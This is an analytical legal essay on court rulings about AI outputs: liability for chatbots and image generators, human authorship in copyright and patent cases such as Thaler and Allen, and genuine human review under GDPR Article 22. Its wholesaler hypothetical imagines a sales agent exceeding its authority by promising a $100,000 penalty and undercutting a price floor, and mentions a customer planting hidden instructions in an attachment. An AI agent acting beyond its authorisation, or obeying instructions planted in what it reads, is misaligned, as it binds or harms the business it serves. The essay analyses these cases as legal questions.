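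In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a company that controlled much less. The company's website generated pictures using another firm's model. When a user asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the site produced images very similar to the character. The court found that the company had infringed copyright. It also found that the company had not taken reasonable care, because it gave rights holders no way to complain, did not warn users about infringement and did not label the images as AI-generated.

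The remedy matched the company's limited control: it had to stop generating the images and pay 10,000 yuan, far less than the 300,000 the claimant sought. The court refused to order the deletion of the Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. During the lawsuit the company had blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get similar pictures with related words. The court expected filters that would work against ordinary prompts.

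Liang describes a separate Ultraman case in which users themselves uploaded pictures of the character to train models on a platform. The platform was liable for helping the users infringe, because it profited and lacked reasonable controls. Comparing that case with *GEMA v. OpenAI* suggests that liability depends heavily on who put the protected work into the system.

### Free speech in the United States

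In the United States, human control also affects whether the Constitution protects a text. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court judgments, so a company sued over its chatbot's words may argue that they are protected speech.

The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content rules to a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if people decide to remove a certain kind of message and build an algorithm to find it, the First Amendment protects their choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting.

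Barrett was less sure about platform owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and just tell it to remove hateful content. If a language model determines what is hateful, it is unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice. She did not answer the question, and no other justice joined her opinion. Her distinction resembles the one in the Singapore cryptocurrency case, because the simpler algorithm she described applies a decision that people have already made. It is also close to the Munich judges' remark that an overview expresses nobody's conviction.

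In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies for negligence and defective design, among other claims. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output was speech and that users had a First Amendment right to receive it.

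Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should qualify. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed her reasoning.

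Her ruling leaves open the possibility that a chatbot's output is sometimes protected speech. A company might show that its staff had trained a chatbot to defend a particular political view, which would be closer to Barrett's first example. But that evidence would also help anyone who sued the company over the content, because proof that its people chose what the chatbot conveys would make it less plausible that the chatbot's statements were an accident.

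### The deciding facts

| Ruling | What the system produced | Fact that weighed most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG München I, AI Overviews | False link between publishers and scams | No linked page contained the claim | Google liable; not final |
| LG Berlin II | Trade marks beside cheap imitations | Google only summarised other people's pages | Google not liable |
| Hamm, clinic chatbot | Invented medical qualifications | The clinic could easily correct the chatbot | Clinic liable; not final |
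| Hangzhou, AI app | Promise of 100,000 yuan | The developer had not authorised the promise | Developer not liable |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Song lyrics | OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and simple prompts retrieved them | OpenAI liable; open to appeal |
| Guangzhou, Ultraman | Pictures of a protected character | The site lacked basic safeguards | Site liable, but no deletion of training data |
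| *Garcia* | Conversations with a teenager | The company did not show that the output was speech | Most claims went ahead; settled |

### An agent that negotiates by email

Suppose a wholesaler of laptop chargers connects an AI agent to its sales mailbox and tells it to agree on prices with business customers. The agent offers an office manager 500 chargers at $24 each, and she accepts. The wholesaler then refuses to deliver because no employee approved the price.

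The Hangzhou reasoning would not help the wholesaler much, because the wholesaler authorised the agent to agree prices and told customers, through the agent, that it was willing to sell. The manager also had good reason to believe the offer, since it came from the wholesaler's own address, concerned the wholesaler's goods and named an ordinary price. Under the electronic transactions law that applies in almost every US state, a contract can be formed even if no human read the emails.

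Perhaps the wholesaler had told the agent never to go below $27. The manager could not see that instruction, so it should not count against her unless the price itself made the problem obvious. An offer of $24 does not, but if the agent had offered 24 cents, a court applying the UN's model law would ask whether she should have realised that the wholesaler did not expect it.

A promise to pay her $100,000 if the chargers arrive a day late is much closer to the Hangzhou promise. Agreeing a price does not normally include agreeing to a penalty worth eight times the order. Her position would be weaker still if she had pushed the agent towards that promise over ten emails, or had hidden instructions to the agent in an attachment. It would be stronger if the wholesaler's standard terms already offered compensation for delays and the agent had only got the amount wrong.

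The wholesaler could add a line to every email explaining that an AI agent wrote it and that no offer is final until an employee confirms it. This is safer than relying on the argument that customers already know AI makes mistakes, which failed in both Munich and Hamm. But the wholesaler also has to actually wait for that confirmation. If it has shipped the last 40 orders based on the agent's emails alone, the manager can fairly say that the line does not describe how the wholesaler does business.

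What the staff do after the promise also matters. If a salesperson reads the exchange on Monday and stays silent while the manager turns down another supplier, a court could treat the silence as acceptance. State Farm lost its case for a similar reason, since its employees knew about the accident and left the policy in force.

The wholesaler may still owe her something even if the agent's promise does not bind it. If the agent wrote that the chargers fit her laptops and they do not, she can bring a claim over the false statement instead, as Air Canada's passenger did. She would normally recover what she lost by relying on the statement, not the sum the agent promised.

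## How much a human must contribute to a work or an invention

A claimant can lose copyright or a patent if people are found to have had little control over the AI system, so most claimants stress how closely they directed it. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, insisted for years that he had not directed his at all.

### A picture with no named human author

In 2019 Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created it. Thaler asked for reconsideration twice and each time confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship".

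Those statements limited what the courts could consider. In court Thaler argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), the trial judge would not consider this argument because it contradicted what he had told the Office. Thaler barely contested that ruling on appeal, so the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) to decide whether he was the author himself. The judges accepted Thaler's own description of the Creativity Machine as having worked alone, and no court made a finding on that point.

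The judges decided that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human author. The act does not define "author", but its rules fit only people. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or children, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Judge Patricia Millett acknowledged that an author need not have children or a home country, but thought that the rules, read together, made no sense for a machine. Companies can hold copyright from the start because the act says an employer is "considered" the author of what an employee creates, but a human must still create it.

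The judges also relied on a 1978 report by a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright. The report called the computer "an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do, much as the judges in Bockhorst's insurance case had thought six years earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) doubts that this is still accurate. It probably isn't, but that weakens the ruling only slightly, because Millett used the report to show what Congress understood by "author" in the 1970s.

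The ruling is narrow in another way. Millett wrote that people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI, and called disputes over how much the AI may contribute "neither here nor there" in a case where the applicant had named only a machine as the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts little practical effect. This makes sense, because most applicants will simply name themselves.

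Thaler's lawyers tried to widen the question by asking the Supreme Court, in Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether an AI system's output can have copyright without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. That wording would also cover someone who had contributed indirectly. The Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

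### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) covers how much a person must contribute, a question Thaler's case did not address. The Office concluded that, with the technology generally available in January 2025, users do not have enough control to be authors if they only write prompts describing the result they want.

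The reasoning starts from an old rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas and the AI system decides how to express them. It gave several technical reasons:

- The system fills gaps and ignores some instructions. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. It got the cat and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood it had asked for, and an unrequested human hand was holding the newspaper.
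- Identical prompts give different results. When the Office ran the cat prompt again, it received a very different picture.
- Some systems rewrite the user's prompt internally before they generate anything.
- Users cannot see how the system turns their words into a picture, so they cannot direct that step.

Revising the prompt many times does not help a user claim authorship, because the US Copyright Office regards each attempt as another roll of the dice and US copyright does not reward effort. The Office also rejected the theory that a user becomes the author by choosing the result she likes. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, had compared such a choice to walking into a gallery in search of a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one that fits.

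The Office rejected the objection that artists have always used chance, because it looks at the degree of control and not at whether the artist could predict the outcome. Jackson Pollock could not control where every drop of paint landed, but he chose the colours, layers and texture and made the movements himself. A wildlife photographer with a fixed camera does not know when an animal will walk past, but chooses the angle, location and exposure.

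This answer is more convincing than the evidence about identical prompts. Many image generators let the user fix the random starting point, so the same prompt always gives the same picture. The user could then get the same cat every time but would still not have chosen its breed, pose or expression.

The Office accepts other human contributions. If a user uploads her own drawing and it remains visible in the result, she keeps copyright in what she drew. She can also claim copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated pictures, or in her own changes to them. The Office expects to revisit its view of prompts if newer tools give users more control, though it thinks tools that optimise prompts automatically might give them less.

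### Allen v. Perlmutter

The case most likely to test this view in court concerns Jason Allen's "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register it that September as sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney, an image generator, and asked him how he had used it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Allen's account. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He picked one, had Midjourney produce four variations on it, and chose one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and used software to increase its resolution. The Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the AI-generated material. Allen declined, and sued when the Office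 refused to register the whole work.

Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, because photographers receive copyright even when chance plays a part, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. The Office's brief relies heavily on Midjourney's own documentation, which warned users that "anything you leave out will be randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One prompt for an owl-shaped pitcher produced twelve quite different pitchers.

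The brief is one party's argument. Its best point is that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 of Allen's 624 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. The Office says that each time, Allen could only take the entire picture or try again. That is slightly too strong, because the variations feature keeps the overall style and composition of the picture a user has picked, so one of his choices did carry over into the next round. Whether choosing one picture from a set and asking for more like it amounts to authorship is a closer question than the dice comparison suggests.

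Allen refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. Nobody can check which features of the picture he asked for, which makes it harder for a court to rule in his favor. The brief also sets aside newer models, released since early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to turn a dress green and leave everything else alone determines at least one feature of the result, so a ruling against Allen would not settle that person's case.

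Both sides asked the federal trial court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial. The judge had not ruled as of July 7, 2026, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the ruling to be the first court decision on how much human creative direction is enough for copyright.

### Chinese courts ask for records

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court had already decided a version of that question in favour of the user. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem. The court held that the picture was a protected work and that Li was its author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70).

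Li had kept his prompts and settings and could show the judges how changing them changed the picture. The judges found that he had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both after seeing an early result. They found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The developer was not the author because it had no plan for this particular picture.

The Copyright Office and the Beijing judges drew opposite conclusions from similar demonstrations. The Office kept the prompt the same, saw the picture change and inferred that the user lacked control. In Beijing, Li changed the prompt and settings, and the judges inferred that he had some control. Both inferences are reasonable, because a user can influence a picture without determining most of it. The Office and the judges disagree about how much influence copyright requires, which an experiment can't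 settle.

Later Chinese courts have protected some AI pictures and refused to protect others. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a half-heart balloon that its creator had developed in Midjourney and Photoshop. But a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and in 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself publicised a case about a cat-shaped pendant that the claimant had lost. In both cases the claimants could not produce original records of how they had developed the pictures, and in the pendant case a reconstruction made afterwards was not enough. Allen would probably have lost in China too, because he kept his prompts secret.

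### DABUS

Thaler made the same argument about inventions. In 2018 he began applying for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and an emergency light that flashes in an unusual pattern, naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor. A patent gives its owner the sole right to exploit an invention for up to about 20 years, and patent law generally gives that right first to the inventor or to someone who acquires it from the inventor.

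In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patents held that an inventor must be a human being, because the statute calls the inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It assumed, without deciding, that Thaler's AI system, DABUS, had devised the inventions on its own, as he claimed. Lord Kitchin wrote that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, but Thaler had refused to say this. The court also held that owning a machine does not by itself give anyone the right to patent what it devises.

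In July 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia took Thaler's description at face value and held that an AI system can be an inventor. He reasoned partly that the word "inventor", like "dishwasher", can describe either a person or a thing that does the job. Five judges of the same court reversed him in April 2022 because Australian law traces the right to a patent back to a human inventor. They noted that nobody in the litigation had explored whether these inventions had a human inventor, and they left that question undecided. Australia's highest court declined to hear the case.

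In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (case X ZB 5/22) refused to accept a machine as inventor but accepted Thaler's fallback wording, which named him as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The judges remarked that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This remark was about AI in general and was not a finding about how DABUS had arrived at the container. The judges concluded that applicants can and must name a human inventor even when AI produced the solution, but they left open what kind of contribution that person must make and how large it must be.

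In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court also rejected DABUS as the inventor and told the patent office to list Thaler. The court reasoned that a person counts as the inventor if they take part in the AI process, recognise the result as an invention and apply for a patent on it.

So the same man, using the same machine, was the inventor in Germany and Switzerland but not in Britain. Much of that difference comes from what he was willing to say in each country about his own role.

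### Does any machine invent without people?

By 2026 AI systems were proving open theorems with little human input, so the German remark looks less safe than it did in 2024. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes one example. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

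A mathematical method alone cannot be patented in Germany, but a network router that uses one in a technical way might be. Suppose an engineer asked a model to design such a router and the model came up with the method.

Read literally, the judges' remark would still be correct, because people trained the model, the engineer chose the problem, and someone checked the answer. But it would also be correct for any machine that people build and switch on, however little they contributed to the idea, so it cannot show that a particular invention has a human inventor. Choosing the problem is a weak claim to inventorship when everyone in the field already knows the problem. Patent law can reward a person for spotting a problem nobody had noticed, but not usually for repeating a famous one. Checking the answer can be hard work, but it happens after someone or something has had the idea.

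The people who prepared the system may also not be the ones applying for the patent. Hundreds of engineers at the developer shaped the model, and none of them had thought about routers. If preparation makes someone an inventor, they have a better claim than the engineer who typed the request. She would qualify if influence on the overall result were enough, because nothing would have happened without her, but a manager who paid for the subscription would then qualify for the same reason.

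The Swiss approach avoids this problem by requiring a smaller human contribution. The engineer would qualify as the inventor because she used the system, recognized its output as an invention, and applied for a patent. This rule is easy to administer, but it gives a monopoly to whoever first asks a question that the same model might answer for anyone.

American law requires more, because an inventor must have conceived the invention, which courts define as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that applied the rules for joint human inventors to human contributions, and withdrew it in November 2025. The replacement treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the people named as inventors.

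Calling the model an instrument does not mean that a person conceived its output. If the engineer first learned of the method by reading the model's answer, it is hard to say that she had a definite idea of it beforehand, and on a strict reading nobody is the inventor. The Patent Office will rarely notice, because it presumes that the people named in an application are the inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, if she sues a competitor and its lawyers ask for her chat logs.

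Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that this kind of inquiry is becoming hopeless, because when an agent changes its approach as it works with a user, nobody can separate the human's share of the result from the machine's. They would give the patent to the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even if the AI supplied the decisive insight. This rule is practical when the contributions can't be separated, but it fits Khanna, Putterman and Song's paper less well, because they could say quite clearly where the main ideas came from.

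### No author, but someone to sue

One could object that courts are inconsistent when they treat an AI system as too autonomous for its output to have a human author, but find enough human control over the same kind of system to hold someone liable for what it produces.

Part of the conflict disappears once users are distinguished from developers. The Copyright Office denies users authorship for almost the same reason that the Munich judges in *GEMA v. OpenAI* held the developer, not the users, responsible for the song lyrics. Both views treat users as having little control over the output, and neither implies that OpenAI wrote the songs.

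A person can also have the control needed for liability without the control needed for authorship. An author has to shape the expression, whereas a company like the German clinic whose chatbot gave false information is liable because it chose to use the system and could have corrected it. If a user reads an AI-generated article that accuses a neighbour of theft and then posts it, a court can hold her responsible for publishing it even though she did not write it.

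Many of the courts' statements about autonomy were not findings. The British and American judges accepted Thaler's account of his system's autonomy because he insisted on it and nobody needed to test it, so a later court can find that a company controls its chatbot without contradicting them.

The two positions conflict when both depend on the same person's control over the same feature. Suppose a court denies an illustrator copyright in a picture because the model, not she, determined what the hero's face would look like. If the face resembles a real actor's, the court cannot then find, without further evidence, that she deliberately designed the likeness. A prompt naming the actor would be such evidence, because the name determines the face in a way that "a handsome man" doesn't, even if it adds nothing original that copyright could protect. The court could also rely on what she did later,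 if she noticed the resemblance and used the picture anyway.

Claimants can contradict themselves more easily than courts do about how much a human contributed. Suppose a charger manufacturer uses an AI agent to design a new cooling system, and its engineer signs a declaration in the US patent application that she is the inventor. If the chargers overheat and an injured customer sues for negligence, the manufacturer may want to argue that the agent chose the design and that nobody at the company understood it well enough to foresee the fault. The customer's lawyer will have the declaration, and the manufacturer will have to explain how its engineer had a complete idea of the cooling system without understanding how it works. If the manufacturer keeps to its argument about the agent, it risks losing the patent.

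## When human review counts as a human decision

Like inventors, companies that use software to judge people have a reason to show that a person did the thinking, because some laws give extra rights to anyone judged by software alone.

The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then there must be safeguards, and where the company relies on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

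A human can therefore be involved before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard the article requires. Companies usually prefer the first, because it also means they don't need an exception.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to ensure that a decision would still count as "solely" automated if an employee's only involvement was one click. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, explains that under the guidelines the human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to a passage quoted on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Dutch judges have applied much the same test.

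### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and remove the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

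A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the judges answered yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They reasoned as follows:

1. The regulation does not define "decision", and the word is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
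2. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. According to the German court's findings, a score that was too low led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. So the score itself affected the person significantly.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank would have to explain, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

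The CJEU considered how much the score determined the outcome, relying on the German court's description of lending practice. It did not look at what the bank's employees did, and they may have read every file. The ruling is therefore hard to avoid by adding a reviewer at the end of the process. Oddly, SCHUFA's legal duties now also depend on how its customers behave. Two agencies could sell identical scores and only one of them would be making decisions, because its customers checked the scores less.

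The fact that the bank followed the score in "almost all cases" also doesn't show that its loan officers weren't using their own judgment, because both careful and careless officers would follow a very accurate score almost every time. It does show that the score mattered a great deal to borrowers, which was all the CJEU needed.

### What Uber could not show about its reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the human reviewers. On April 4, 2023, it gave three linked judgments on claims by drivers, most of them from London, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud.

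According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts besides the software's information. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this process as meaningful human intervention because two employees had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

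The appeal judges disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the result, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the judges had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had based a decision on a conversation with a blocked driver. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

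Uber used the same software in all four cases, but the fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The interview could give a reviewer information the software did not have, and it left evidence that a person had been involved.

The judges found only that Uber had failed to disprove that its Kraków team approved everything without looking. Fountain Court (2023), written by a barrister who advised the drivers, presents the ruling as a rejection of "humans in the loop". That reading is a little broad, since a company with better records might have won with the same protocols.

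Among other things, the Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" that the company assigned to them. The court treated such scores as automated decisions, months before the CJEU reached a similar view of SCHUFA's scores. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still had not complied with the appeal judges' order to hand over information and owed €584,000 in penalties (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

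In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about it. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber has appealed. It says it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review, and it disputes that computers permanently removed drivers with low ratings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

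In another Dutch case, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. The court has not yet ruled on the claim. A person could hardly review each ride offer while a passenger waits, so Uber would presumably need one of the article's exceptions.

### The right to an explanation

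If a court rejects a company's claim that human review made a decision a human one, the company also has to explain its system. In the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet was unfavourable.

The CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula is not enough, because the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision. The judges suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides'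 interests.

A reviewer who cannot get this sort of explanation herself is badly placed to spot a mistake. Because the Amsterdam judges limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, companies also have an incentive to stage a review. A company that proves its employee took part no longer owes the explanation under that provision. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading of Austria's data protection authority. Metikoš was writing before the EU finished its AI Act, which added a separate right to an explanation for many high-risk systems. That right also covers decisions a person made based on the system's output.

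### A letter that nobody had read

A person in Europe gains rights if no human really made a decision about them, but in Australia, Joseph Pintarich lost about A$335,000 in interest relief for much the same reason.

Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including around A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart, Celantano, discussed the request with both men in December 2014 and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated and posted a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time.

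Celantano had not read the letter. He testified that the wording about interest should not have been there, and that he had not decided on the waiver because he thought the sum was above his authority. The sum was in fact within his authority. The office later refused most of the waiver, and Pintarich argued that the office had already granted it.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay but none about the waiver, so no decision to waive interest had been made.

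Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the act was within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. He saw no difference between this case and that of an official who dictates a letter and signs it unread, who cannot later disown the typist's mistakes. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process before every decision may be becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that, and the spread of AI agents that write letters has strengthened his argument.

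The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success, according to *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018). The ruling it left in place is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerned one statutory power, and both sides accepted that the power required a decision. Pintarich also raised contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold someone to an assurance another person relied on) too late for the judges to consider them. Some Australian statutes expressly provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's. Where no statute does, though, an agency can benefit from its officer's inattention. State Farm lost with a similar argument in 1972, but that case concerned a private contract.

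### Signs of a real review

These cases and the guidelines suggest that five facts about a reviewer matter: authority, information, competence, time and a record of disagreeing with the system. No court has turned them into a formal test, and some matter more than others.

A reviewer needs authority in practice as well as on paper. Celantano had the power to waive the interest but did not use it because he believed he lacked it. A reviewer whose manager questions every reversal is in nearly the same position. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

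The Amsterdam judges seem to have decided the Uber case on what information the reviewers had. Someone who sees only the software's output can check whether it is plausible, but not whether it is right. A reviewer's competence is harder to prove than their access to information, because it includes knowing how the system tends to fail. Neither the CJEU nor the Amsterdam judges examined anyone's training.

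None of them set a minimum review time either. But time is often the easiest fact to establish because software keeps timestamps, as with the overnight rejection in Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

How often a reviewer overrules the system needs the most careful interpretation. A reviewer who overrules it in 2% of cases may be catching every mistake, or she may be reversing good decisions at random and letting the mistakes through. The useful figure is how often she overrules the system when it is wrong, which a company can measure by adding decisions it knows are wrong to her queue.

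In a similar study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 45%.

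The participants were trained people doing their own job, with the image in front of them. The sample was small and no patient depended on the result, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work. But the design resembles ordinary use in one important way, because reviewers learn to trust a system that is usually right.

The pattern is similar in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job candidates with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group over equally qualified candidates from another. Participants chose the groups at about equal rates without biased recommendations, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were strongly biased.

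However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that the tendency to defer may not be specific to machines. It does little to help a company that relies on human review, though, because a reviewer who defers to everyone is still not checking the algorithm's advice.

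### What regulators expect for agents

Most of the guidance on human review predates agents and deals with single decisions, such as those on loan or job applications. An agent may take dozens of small steps before anything affects a person, and the reviewer may approve only the last one.

The voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to choose the points at which a person must approve an agent's actions, such as before irreversible ones. It also advises them to check whether their human oversight still works, because people tend to trust automated systems. A 2026 report on agentic AI by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. Neither document specifies how many approvals per hour are too many.

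In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that under this text a company could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Whether a human reviewer was merely symbolic would then matter less wherever one of the conditions applied.

### 400 approvals an hour

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to manage the accounts of individual sellers. The agent sends reminders, requests documents, hides listings and closes the accounts of people it flags as likely sellers of counterfeit chargers. An employee must approve every action, and she approves 400 an hour.

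A reviewer who handles 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each, or seven and a half if she takes a ten-minute break. In that time she can read a short summary and click, but she can't open a seller's file or ask the seller anything.

But the average could be misleading. Most of the 400 actions are probably reminders and document requests, which don't affect anyone significantly and so fall outside Article 22. If 380 of them take five seconds each, she has 1,700 seconds left for 20 account closures, or 85 seconds each. The marketplace should keep a timestamp for each action, because the average alone would count against it.

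On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a court would ask how much the outcome depends on the agent's proposal. If the marketplace closes nearly every account the agent proposes to close, the proposal is probably the decision, and 85 seconds of review would not change that. If an outside firm supplied a fraud score that the agent relied on heavily, that firm could be treated as making the decision, as SCHUFA was. A vendor that only runs the agent on the marketplace's instructions probably would not be, and the marketplace would have to answer for the decision.

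To satisfy the Amsterdam judges, the marketplace would have to produce cases in which the employee looked beyond the agent's summary, heard from a seller and changed the outcome. Having a second employee approve her decisions would add little, since Uber had two. A seller whom the marketplace interviewed before closing the account would probably lose, as the fourth Uber driver did.

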